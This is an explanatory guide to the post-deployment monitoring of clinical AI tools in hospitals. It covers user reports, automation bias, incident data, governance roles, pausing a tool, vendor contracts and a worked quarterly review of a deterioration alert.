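Comments are usually more informative than ratings. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant that answers questions about patients' records at a Brussels university hospital. During the pilot, one physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer but commented that it had misreported an eye operation, an error that a count of ratings alone would have recorded as a success. Another called the system "amazing" but gave a thumbs-down because it couldn't see the patient's cancer history.

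Override comments can point to faults in an alert's design. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, about a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, notes that comments can show an alert appears at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. But many comment boxes contain little of use. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers older, rule-based alerts at two Saudi hospitals, users typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

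Workarounds can begin with a misunderstanding. *Patient misidentification and data integrity risks in ultrasound imaging* reports a case, again without AI, from a delivery ward. Staff often didn't know that the ultrasound machine sent completed scans to storage automatically, so they skipped steps needed to file them correctly, and some scans ended up in the wrong place. The staff had no reason to ask for help, because the machine seemed to them to be working.

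### One question, six causes

A ward screen might show deterioration scores in green, amber or red, with red starting at 65. A nurse who sees a patient marked red sitting up and eating breakfast might ask, "Why is this patient red today?" The table lists six possible causes and a check for each.

| Cause | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training | The nurse is new and doesn't know what red means | Trained colleagues explain it correctly |
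| Unclear display | Red means high risk here but an overdue task on the next screen | Trained colleagues get it wrong too |
| Use outside the intended purpose | The patient is on a maternity ward, but the score is for general medical patients | Compare the patient and unit with the go-live record |
| Changed workflow | Night staff now enter vital signs in one batch, so the score uses an old blood pressure | Compare the times of measurement and entry |
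| Changed output | An update lowered the red threshold to 60 | Read the change log and rerun the same data on the old settings |
| Model error | The data and settings were right, but the model overestimated the risk | Have a clinician review the chart without seeing the score |

A reviewer could work through the checks in this order:

1. Save what the user saw, including the score, its inputs, the time and the software version. A score that updates every 15 minutes may have changed before anyone investigates. Ask what the user expected to see and what they did next.
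2. Compare the inputs with the chart, including when staff measured and entered them. Then rerun the same inputs on the old settings.
3. Compare the patient, the unit and the decision at hand with the go-live record.
4. Ask the user and a few trained colleagues, separately, what red means and what they should do about it.
5. If these checks find nothing, ask a clinician to judge the patient's risk using only what was in the chart at the time.

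The data checks come early because it is tempting to decide that the user needs training and close the ticket without testing that explanation. The reviewer should also finish the list after finding one cause. If night staff enter vital signs in a batch, both the workflow change and the screen need attention, because the nurse might have spotted the problem herself if the screen had shown the age of the blood pressure reading.

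Model error comes last because a single wrong output is weak evidence of it. At a positive predictive value (PPV) of 20%, four out of five flagged patients don't deteriorate, even when the tool works as expected. Several wrong flags for the same kind of patient are more worrying.

A comment from the Brussels pilot shows how easily a reviewer could mistake the cause of a problem. A physician wrote, "The AI seems to have access to imaging reports, but not pathology?" The hospital's system had not indexed pathology results correctly, so the model never received them, and a better model would have left them out too. But the software had logged the problem as an omission, which sounds like a model error.

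An output can also be correct but almost impossible to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a hypothetical diabetes tool that reports risk as log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. To turn log odds of x into a probability, the user would have to calculate 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). A doctor could read 0.2 as a 20% risk when it means 55%. Doctors could misdiagnose patients every day this way, yet there may be nothing to report because the algorithm hasn't malfunctioned.

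Software can help sort large numbers of comments, but someone should read what it sets aside. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) grouped 467 comments from users of an AI scribe at a large US hospital system. On the first pass, their software labelled 148 as noise, although these clearly included safety problems.

### Reports per 1,000 outputs

The number of reports means little without the number of outputs. In Brussels, the share of answers that users rated fell from 5.8% during the one-month pilot to less than 1% in the first five months or so of hospital-wide use. The number of ratings fell much less, from 47 in the pilot month to about 37 a month (190 in total), because monthly use had grown about sixfold.

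The usual measure is:

Reports per 1,000 outputs = (reports ÷ outputs) × 1,000

Calculating it separately for each unit and shift can show where to look. The figures below are imaginary.

| Unit and shift | Outputs | Reports | Reports per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A, day | 4,000 | 12 | 3 |
| Ward A, night | 1,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Ward B, day | 500 | 4 | 8 |
| Ward B, night | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Ward A's day shift sends the most reports, but its night shift sends three times as many per output. If both shifts had the same underlying rate, the night shift would send 9 or more of the ward's 21 reports only about one time in 70. Ward B's night shift sent no reports, which is harder to interpret. At the overall rate of about 4 per 1,000 outputs, it should have sent about two, and it would send none by chance about one time in eight.

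These calculations assume that each report is independent of the others, which may not be true if one user reports often. The 467 comments in Dai and colleagues' study came from 50,123 visits, about 9 per 1,000, but one physician sent 151 of them and 415 of the 470 physicians sent none. Of the safety-related comments, 17% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because a single sleep specialist commented often. Dai and colleagues don't conclude that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. A reviewer should therefore count how many people sent reports as well as how many reports they sent.

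Knowing how many outputs users opened also helps. If Ward B's night staff opened only 20 of their 500, their silence provides almost no evidence about the tool's quality.

### Use problems in safety reports

Reports to regulators give some idea of how often confusion leads to harm. Manufacturers and hospitals must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. A 2023 study, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, was the first systematic analysis of these reports for AI devices and is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 266 reports on 25 devices, submitted between 2015 and October 2021, and assigned each report a main cause.

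| Main cause | Reports | Reports with harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use problem | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Use problems made up 7% of the reports but nearly a quarter of those that described harm. Reports of use problems were 4.2 times as likely to describe harm as other reports (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). However, that estimate is based on only 18 reports of use problems, and 184 of the 266 reports were about a single mammography device, mostly its mechanical faults. Reporting habits may also have inflated the ratio, because a manufacturer will probably report a broken part even if nobody was hurt, while a misunderstanding that hurts nobody may never be reported to the FDA.

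Five of the use problems involved people who checked a home electrocardiogram (ECG) device while having a heart attack. The device reported a normal heart rhythm, and at least one person delayed seeking care. The manufacturer attributed these events to use error because the device was labelled as not detecting heart attacks. Under the sorting procedure, these events count as use outside the intended purpose, but they also involve an unclear display, since a frightened person with chest pain could easily take "normal" to mean that nothing is wrong.

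Later analyses cover more devices but don't settle how common use problems are. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices and found 489 reported events, all involving just 36 of the devices. Under the FDA's categories, 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and 1 was a death, so about 6% involved injury or death. These categories don't show why an event happened, and they may miss some harm. In the 2023 study, 25 reports were officially coded as injuries and 1 as a death, but the researchers found harm in 43 reports when they read the full descriptions.

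Cohen (2025) assessed reports on about 950 AI devices approved from 2010 to 2023 and judged the FDA's system insufficient for evaluating their safety and effectiveness. The full paper, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found that many events coded as algorithm malfunctions were errors by technicians or analysts. Counts of use problems based on the codes alone will therefore be too low. Because nobody records how often people use each device, none of these studies can give a rate of harm per use.

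Hospitals' own reports describe a wider range of situations. The Patient Safety Authority searched a limited sample of Pennsylvania reports for events involving AI. Most described AI that caught a problem, such as a finding on a scan that a person had missed. In some cases, AI software correctly predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff couldn't arrive before the patient fell. In another case, a new AI program for patient monitors produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one. A form that covered only AI errors might have missed both problems.

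### When silence is bad news

A unit that reports nothing may have a good tool, or its staff may have stopped using it, stopped checking it or never got into the habit of reporting. Under-reporting is common throughout healthcare. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that more than 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records never appear in official reports.

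Griot and colleagues suggest several reasons why clinicians in Brussels rarely gave feedback. They were busy, the software let them carry on without rating anything, and adding a reason or comment took another click. If an answer was good enough, they had little to gain by saying so. Users of a scribe have another reason not to give feedback, because a doctor who corrects a wrong dose has already solved the immediate problem. Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of comments doesn't mean a lack of safety concerns.

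The Patient Safety Authority notes that staff may leave AI out of an incident report if they don't realise that the software uses it, and that a bad recommendation may come to light only much later. It asks staff to include "AI" and the product's name in their reports. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, recommends that hospitals add AI categories to their incident forms and define what counts as an AI-related safety event. Some health systems have begun adding ways to flag AI problems and collecting the reports centrally, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

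Managers are often uncertain too. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 124 hospital quality and safety leaders by ECRI, a patient safety non-profit. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading. 9% knew of an error that had reached a patient or influenced a decision, and more than a third weren't sure.

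A high reporting rate can be a good sign. The Pennsylvania nurse's unit was the only one to complain about the pagers and the only one whose staff had noticed that their alarms were missing. A hospital that makes reporting easier or starts answering the people who report should expect the rate to rise. If a manager treats that rise as a failure, staff will learn not to report problems.

A hospital can estimate how many errors go unreported by comparing users' reports with errors found independently. Suppose a reviewer checks a random sample of notes and finds 20 serious errors, of which users had reported only 1. Then users report about 5% of serious errors, and 10 reports from the whole hospital might represent about 200 serious errors. This estimate is very rough, but it is better than assuming that users reported every error.

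### Automation bias and complacency

Users can report only what they notice. Automation bias leads people to accept wrong outputs, while automation complacency leads them to monitor the system poorly. AHRQ notes that complacency is a particular risk with highly reliable systems, because people become less watchful when errors are rare.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

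| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A missing prompt can also mislead readers. In an eye-tracking study that *Augmentation or erosion* also reviews, 10 breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They were unlikely to report a fault, because there was no prompt on the screen for them to question.

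Written advice can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

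About 70% of the participants consulted the AI's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The 14-point average includes physicians who didn't consult them and cases where the advice was correct, so reading a wrong answer probably had a larger effect. The trial doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained comparison group.

Explaining an output doesn't reliably solve the problem. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when a systematically biased AI advised them. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. Warnings about particular answers may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, half saw the AI's general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating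 of each recommendation by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital that adopted such ratings would need to check them too, since a green light on a wrong answer could make matters worse.

These experiments probably don't show how large the effect is in daily practice. They used errors in 30% to 50% of the test cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Frequent errors might make people suspicious, so complacency could be worse with a tool that is right 99% of the time. But clinicians may take more care with real patients. The effect may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion* cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

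Evidence from real care is mixed. *From model failure to system harm* reports that reviewers found harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits at 16 Kenyan clinics. In 67 of those visits (58%), the advice appeared in the final notes. But a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious harm related to the tool. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that physicians with the chatbot weren't simply adopting its conclusions, but it could also mean that some of them hardly used it.

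The long-term effects are even less clear. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that 31 raised patient safety concerns. Few discussed whether clinicians who mostly supervise automation become slower to notice its errors, and none tested this systematically over time.

### Finding confusion that nobody reports

Many users won't report a problem, so someone has to look for it. A clinical lead in Boston told Khan and Schnipper that users' only way to give feedback on alerts was a comment section, which "most of the time is very angry". Another said talking to users was important but the hospital had not invested in it.

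User interviews can be short. Khan and Schnipper's took between 10 and 30 minutes each. For a standing review, the interviewer could show a real output with the patient's details removed and ask what it means, what the user would do next, and what would make them doubt it. "Do you understand the score?" is a poor question because most people will say yes. Asking users to explain the score can reveal a serious misunderstanding, such as a nurse's belief that a score of 65 means a 65% chance of deterioration.

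Ten interviews are enough to find a common misunderstanding but not to measure how many users share it. If 20% of users hold the same wrong belief, there is about an 11% chance that none of the ten will hold it. If four of the ten do, the true share could be from 12% to 74%. The reviewer should choose people from the roster instead of asking for volunteers, and include night staff, temporary staff and people who rarely open the tool. Asking the same questions in several teams can show whether staff take red to mean "call the doctor" on one ward and "check again in an hour" on another.

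Observation can reveal habits that users no longer notice or would rather not mention. The observer might see a nurse copy scores onto a whiteboard, where they soon go out of date, or a doctor open a second screen to find out why a patient is flagged red. It is best to ask about these habits afterwards, without implying that the person did something wrong. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so the observer should compare what they see with usage logs from ordinary days.

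The logs may also contain signs of confusion. Griot and colleagues suggest recording the time until a user's next question as an indirect measure of quality. A user who asks an assistant the same thing three times in different words probably didn't get a useful answer, even if they never press the feedback button. These signs won't appear when a user accepts a convincing wrong answer, so Griot and colleagues also suggest reviewing a sample of conversations.

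Patients can also help find errors, particularly with scribes and drafted messages. AHRQ recommends encouraging them to speak up when a visit summary or treatment plan seems wrong or unclear. A patient who asks, "Why does my summary say I take this drug?" may have found an error in a summary the doctor signed. The hospital should sort that question the same way it sorts a nurse's.

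## Running the review and acting on the answers

Answering the four questions helps only if somebody acts on the answers, and in many hospitals it is unclear who should. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews with people who work on healthcare AI, most of whom described ad hoc monitoring. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical center recalled that the center had monitored nothing about five years earlier. Because any monitoring was better than none, its first rule was to check each tool at least once a year.

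### The inventory and the tool owner

The first job is to list the AI tools in use, because a hospital can't review a tool it doesn't know it has. The Royal College of Radiologists explains in its draft *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools* that this is a legal duty for some tools in the UK. Since October 2024, providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret medical images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. Each entry gives the company, the brand name, the current version, the year the software was first installed and the year the current version went into clinical use.

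A standing review needs more than that. Someone who wants to know why alerts fell in March needs the exact date of the last update, not just the year. MRI and ultrasound don't use ionising radiation, so tools that read only those scans fall outside the duty, as do sepsis scores and AI scribes. A hospital-wide inventory would cover all of these tools and also record each one's owner, the units that use it, its risk level, the fallback when it is off, and the dates of its last and next reviews.

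The tool owner calls the meeting and follows up on the actions afterwards, but doesn't have to analyse the data. IHI describes organisations that share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Each can spot faults the others would miss, but each can also assume another is dealing with a problem, so one of the three should be the owner. The Digital Medicine Society also recommends a named steward for every model. Oregon's flu alert stayed off because one person was on leave, so the owner also needs a deputy.

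The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US healthcare industry body, includes a responsibility matrix. The matrix shows who does each task, who answers for it, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. If a vendor updates a deterioration alert, for example, the IT department might install the update, the tool owner might answer for it, the data scientist might advise on it, and the ward managers might be told in advance.

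### Who attends, and how often

According to Henry, the minimum team in the AMA toolkit is a clinical champion, a data scientist or statistician who knows the tool, and an administrative leader. IHI's three-person team has an IT professional instead of the administrator. A review probably needs both, since the IT professional may be the only member who knows about a recent upgrade, and only the administrator can restore a staff position that the tool depends on. It also needs someone who uses the tool, preferably from the night shift. In a small clinic, one person may fill several of these roles.

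Senior leaders should hear the results. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (September 2025), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, recommend regular reports to the hospital's governing board. At Stanford Health Care, top executives sit on the AI committees instead of waiting for a report, its chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, said in a webinar covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

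The Joint Commission and CHAI don't set a fixed interval between reviews. They suggest basing the frequency on how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. They say tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools that help with administration or documentation. That rule is sensible for a program that schedules beds, but it seems too relaxed for an AI scribe, because the next doctor may read "continue chemotherapy" in its note and act on it.

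One possible schedule is:

| Risk | Example | Figures | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Deterioration or sepsis alert | Monthly, with automatic alarms | Quarterly |
| Medium | Scribe, drafted replies | Quarterly sample of notes | Twice a year |
| Low | Bed scheduling | Twice a year | Yearly |

A hospital with ten tools at each level would hold 70 meetings a year, more than one a week, so most have to be short. The owner can help by sending two pages beforehand, arranged under the four questions: the record of workflow assumptions checked against current rosters, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the share of late alerts, the change log with any control chart signals, and the users' reports with a few interview notes.

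Detecting a change can take less work than measuring a tool's accuracy, which requires an expert to establish what each disputed scan really showed. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that it may be enough to compare how often the AI and the radiologists' reports agree before and after a given date, as long as the department uses the same method each time. A department could run that comparison every month and involve the expert only when the agreement rate changes.

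### Stanford's framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care now uses. The framework is built around a mandate to take specific actions, decided in advance, when a tool doesn't behave as intended. Monitoring is also meant to inform decisions about which tools to update, modify or decommission.

The framework rests on three principles. *System integrity* concerns whether the software is running properly. It covers uptime, runtime errors, and the unintended effects of changes in surrounding IT systems, so the new amiodarone code in Boston would belong here. *Performance* concerns whether the tool stays accurate as medical practice changes and the input data change with it. *Impact* concerns whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients.

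Under each principle, a monitoring plan lists the metrics, when to review them, who must act when a metric changes, and what action to take. Keyes and colleagues apply this approach to predictive and generative tools. The table shows how a hospital might fill in such a plan for an alert and a scribe. The entries are invented, not Stanford's.

| Tool and principle | Metric | Review | Who acts | Planned action |
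|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: integrity | Hours without scores; missing blood tests | Daily, automatic | IT manager | Start paper scores, repair the data feed |
| Alert: performance | PPV and sensitivity by ward | Monthly | Data scientist | Check the data, then recalibrate |
| Alert: impact | Share of alerts with a prompt bedside response | Monthly | Clinical lead | Fix staffing or restrict the hours |
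| Scribe: integrity | Drafts that fail or arrive late | Daily, automatic | IT manager | Tell doctors to write their own notes |
| Scribe: performance | Serious errors in 100 sampled notes | Quarterly | Clinical lead | At 4 errors, stop use in the affected clinic |
| Scribe: impact | Doctors' evening hours spent on notes | Quarterly | Administrator | If there is no saving after a year, retire it |

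The last column is the most valuable because people fill it in before they have a stake in the result. Once a tool is popular, its supporters can explain away almost any bad figure. If the plan already requires stopping use of the scribe after four serious errors, they can only dispute whether there were four.

Integrity corresponds roughly to unaccounted-for changes, performance to the accuracy part of useful outputs, and impact to whether an output still leads to a helpful action. User confusion has no separate heading, but it can be the first sign of a problem in any of the three.

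Impact is the hardest to define. Sharp said that Stanford uses scribes to improve doctors' visits with patients rather than to fit in more visits. A finance department that counted visits per day might want to retire such a scribe while the doctors wanted to keep it, even though both had read the figures correctly. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is difficult to apply because of conflicting priorities, differing definitions of success, and its cost for health systems with limited resources. A hospital should therefore write down at go-live what each tool is for.

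### Early reviews

Some events should prompt a review before the next meeting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends one after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* adds the return of a known failure. The failures in earlier sections suggest three more triggers: the loss of staff who respond to the output, use on a new ward, and new equipment that supplies the data.

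Numerical triggers are useful, but they can miss problems and raise false alarms. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an automatic alert when the population stability index passes 0.25 or when accuracy differs between groups of patients by more than 10%. The first trigger would have missed the missing laboratory values in the earlier example, where the index was only 0.23. The second would often go off in small groups, because two wrong predictions in a group of 20 patients change its accuracy by 10 percentage points. Any clinician who uses a tool should also be able to ask for a review without showing that a number has crossed a threshold.

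When a trigger fires, the owner first has to judge how serious the problem is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes considering how widespread the problem is, how long it lasts and how it affects patients. One wrong score on one ward can wait until the next meeting. A missing blood test that lowers everyone's score needs attention the same day, even if nobody has yet come to harm.

### Who may pause a tool

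It should be easy to pause a tool and harder to restart it. The nurse or doctor in charge of a ward might be allowed to pause a tool there for the rest of a shift, provided they tell the tool owner. The owner might extend the pause to the whole hospital until an emergency meeting within two working days, and only that meeting could restart the tool. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* recommends agreeing on this kind of escalation route beforehand, so that worrying results reach people with the authority to decide.

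Pausing an AI tool isn't always safe, however. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that switching off an AI grader that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard. Pausing a deterioration alert could likewise leave patients with no warning system if the fallback is a paper score that half the nurses have never filled in. Staff should confirm that the fallback works before the pause, and the pause order should name the fallback and the person who checked it.

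The hospital should also check whether it can actually pause the tool, which an annual drill would show. A ward nurse may have the authority to pause it but be unable to do so at 3 a.m. if the only person who can change the settings works office hours for the vendor.

### What the guidance asks for and what the law requires

Most official advice to hospitals is voluntary, including the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, which Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The guidance recommends a governance structure with a designated leader, regular testing, a dashboard, training, checks for bias, and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events to an independent organisation. One route for such reports is ECRI, a patient safety non-profit whose reporting network began taking reports of AI errors in August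 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to use their existing quality and safety committees where possible. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that existing patient safety systems have difficulty detecting AI risks, because they often depend on a clinician, patient or relative noticing that something is wrong. An existing committee can still run the review, but it can't rely on incident reports alone for evidence.

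On 27 May 2026, CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks covering eight areas, from AI policy to managing outside suppliers. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. It covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but not individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health was the first organisation to earn it, according to Hughes (2026) in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*. The American College of Radiology's similar accreditation program for radiology facilities will begin with 10 pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

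A certificate shows that a hospital has a process for checking its tools, but not whether last month's sepsis alerts were any good. The voluntary standards may still come to matter in court. *AI Governance in Health Care*, by the US law firm Baker Donelson, suggests that certified hospitals could use the certificate as evidence of responsible practice, while hospitals without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny.

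The AMA's five steps are to make a monitoring plan, assign a team, keep up with guidelines and regulations, carry out the monitoring, and communicate the results. The last step is easy to neglect, but Henry writes that users should learn what the monitoring has found and developers should hear about any concerns.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives the most practical advice of the three. It wants one designated person in each department to report regularly to the clinical director, and it sorts the checks into people (whether readers rely on the AI too much or too little), process (whether the software processes all the relevant scans promptly) and product (whether it still finds what it should). It also tells departments to report adverse incidents to the UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, whether or not the vendor does. Incidents include events that almost caused an injury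 or that affected somebody's diagnosis or treatment, so a department shouldn't wait for proof of harm.

The binding duties are narrower, and several fall on the manufacturer.

| Rule or guidance | Main demand | Binding on the hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Designated leader, risk-based monitoring, board reports | No |
| AMA toolkit | Monitoring plan, team of at least three, feedback to users | No |
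| Royal College of Radiologists | Designated person, regular audits, incident reports | No |
| UK medical radiation regulations | Inventory of image-reading software | Yes |
| British device surveillance rules | Monitoring throughout a device's lifetime | No, on the manufacturer |
| US device reporting rules | Reports of deaths and serious injuries | Yes, for regulated devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring of high-risk systems after sale | No, on the supplier |
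| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Oversight, monitoring and log-keeping by users | Yes, once it applies |

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for high-risk AI in medical devices were to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to August 2028 at the latest, so a European hospital should confirm the date for each tool.

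*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* divides the supplier's monitoring under Article 72 into technical, clinical and organisational parts. The organisational part includes staff training and use outside the instructions, which a supplier can hardly observe remotely, so the paper recommends that the purchase agreement state who monitors what.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment in September 2025 on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, but that request doesn't require hospitals to do anything. The rules for generative AI devices were also unsettled in October 2026, when the American Hospital Association sent the FDA its views on potential frameworks, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Many AI scribes and some risk scores aren't regulated devices, so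 a US hospital's contract for those tools may protect it more than federal device law does.

### What to put in the vendor contract

*Healthcare AI Supply Chains Need Lifecycle Risk Control* argues that ordinary software contracts are inadequate for AI because they are written for products that keep working the same way. Two law firms have published lists that cover many of the missing terms. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* includes access to performance data, deadlines for reporting and fixing a decline in performance, and the customer's right to approve significant changes to the algorithm. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) adds performance guarantees and a duty to notify providers of known defects.

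Turned into terms that a tool owner could enforce, these might read as follows. The time limits are only examples.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days before any planned change, sent to the tool owner, with a version number and a list of what changed |
| Testing | Access to the old and new versions side by side before the switch |
| Delay | The hospital may postpone an update for 90 days, except for urgent security fixes |
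| Rollback | The vendor restores the previous version within 24 hours of a request |
| Logs | Time, inputs, output, version and user's response for every output, in a form the hospital can export |
| Defects | Notice within two working days of any serious fault found at any customer's site |
| Ending | The hospital keeps the logs and may leave without penalty if the tool falls below an agreed standard |

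Testing two versions of a tool side by side can reveal differences that could affect patient care. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a software update to a tool that measures lung nodules, small growths that doctors monitor in case they are cancer. When a department compared both versions' results on the same scans, the number of nodules differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the sizes differed by enough to alter follow-up. A hospital without the old version's results could easily have mistaken these differences for growth or shrinkage in the nodules.

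The rollback clause is the hardest to get, because a scribe vendor that rents its language model from another company may be unable to restore a version that company has withdrawn. In that case, a right to suspend both use and payment is more realistic. Community health centers also have limited power to negotiate with vendors, according to CHAI slides published by the New York association CHCANYS. A small clinic might do better to buy jointly with others, or to ask every vendor the same questions and choose the one with the best answers. The radiologists' draft contains a list of such questions, including how the supplier communicates updates and whether it tests performance again afterwards.

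Hospitals should also check which uses the contract excludes. Morgan Lewis warns that a party may try to limit its liability by restricting high-risk uses, and advises that any such limits should match how the parties intend to use the tool. For example, an emergency department that scans children every night needs a contract that covers their scans.

### Six possible decisions

A review should end in one of six decisions, or in different decisions for different wards or shifts.

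| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Keep | The tool works and people can act on it |
| Retrain users | The tool and workflow are sound but people misread the output |
| Adjust | A new threshold, display or schedule would fix the fault |
| Restrict | The tool works for some patients, places or hours but not others |
| Pause | It may be causing harm, or nobody can tell, and the fallback works |
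| Retire | It no longer helps and a repair isn't worth the cost |

The radiologists' draft gives an example of an adjustment. While researchers were retrospectively evaluating an AI tool at one breast-screening site, a routine upgrade changed how the mammography system processed images. The share of examinations that the AI marked for recall tripled, to nearly 50%, although nobody had altered the AI. A new threshold for the upgraded images brought the rate back to an acceptable level, and the tool remained highly sensitive to cancers.

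Another of its cases concerns a triage tool that moved abnormal head CTs to the top of the reporting list in a busy emergency department. The tool wasn't designed for children, but staff didn't know this. A radiographer noticed an abnormality on a child's scan but didn't flag it, assuming that the software would, and the report of a brain bleed came several hours late. The department made staff aware of the incident and changed the reporting system so that every child's head CT goes straight to the top of the list. Adults still benefited from the AI, and children's safety no longer depended on staff remembering the tool's limits.

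A hospital should plan how to retire an AI tool before the need arises. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends defining failure in advance and planning how to remove a failing tool safely. The hospital should follow the same plan if technical support ends, for example because the vendor goes out of business. Somebody has to find every checklist, order form and staffing plan that relies on the tool's output, tell users when the tool will be switched off, and make sure the replacement is running. The hospital should stop sending patient data to the vendor but keep the old logs, because questions about a patient's care can arise years later.

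The same framework suggests "sunset" clauses for tools that a hospital cannot monitor. Permission to use the tool would expire after a short period unless it passed a new validation. If staff were too busy to review the tool, it would then stop instead of continuing to run by default. Stopping a safety alert automatically could be dangerous, so a named person should first have to decide whether to turn it off.

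### A quarterly review from start to finish

A hypothetical hospital uses a deterioration alert on four medical wards. When a patient's score reaches 65, the software alerts the ward nurse and a response team, who go to the bedside. On 8 October the tool owner meets the clinical lead, a data scientist, an IT manager, an administrator and a night nurse to review July to September. The baseline is January to March, the first quarter after go-live.

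| | January–March | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 10 | 10 |
| PPV | 20% (180 of 900) | 20% (184 of 920) |
| Day alerts with a bedside response in 30 minutes | 90% (486 of 540) | 90% (497 of 552) |
| Night alerts with a bedside response in 30 minutes | 85% (306 of 360) | 40% (147 of 368) |
| Questions from day staff | 2 | 2 |
| Questions from night staff | 1 | 12 |

*Does the workflow still hold?* It does by day but not at night. Funding for the night response team ended on 30 June, and since then a ward nurse has had to find the doctor on call, who covers two buildings. About 74 of the 368 night alerts were correct. If staff respond to correct and false alerts equally often, about 44 of them went without a prompt response, compared with 11 at the old rate. The lost cover therefore accounts for roughly 33 late or missing responses to correct alerts in the quarter.

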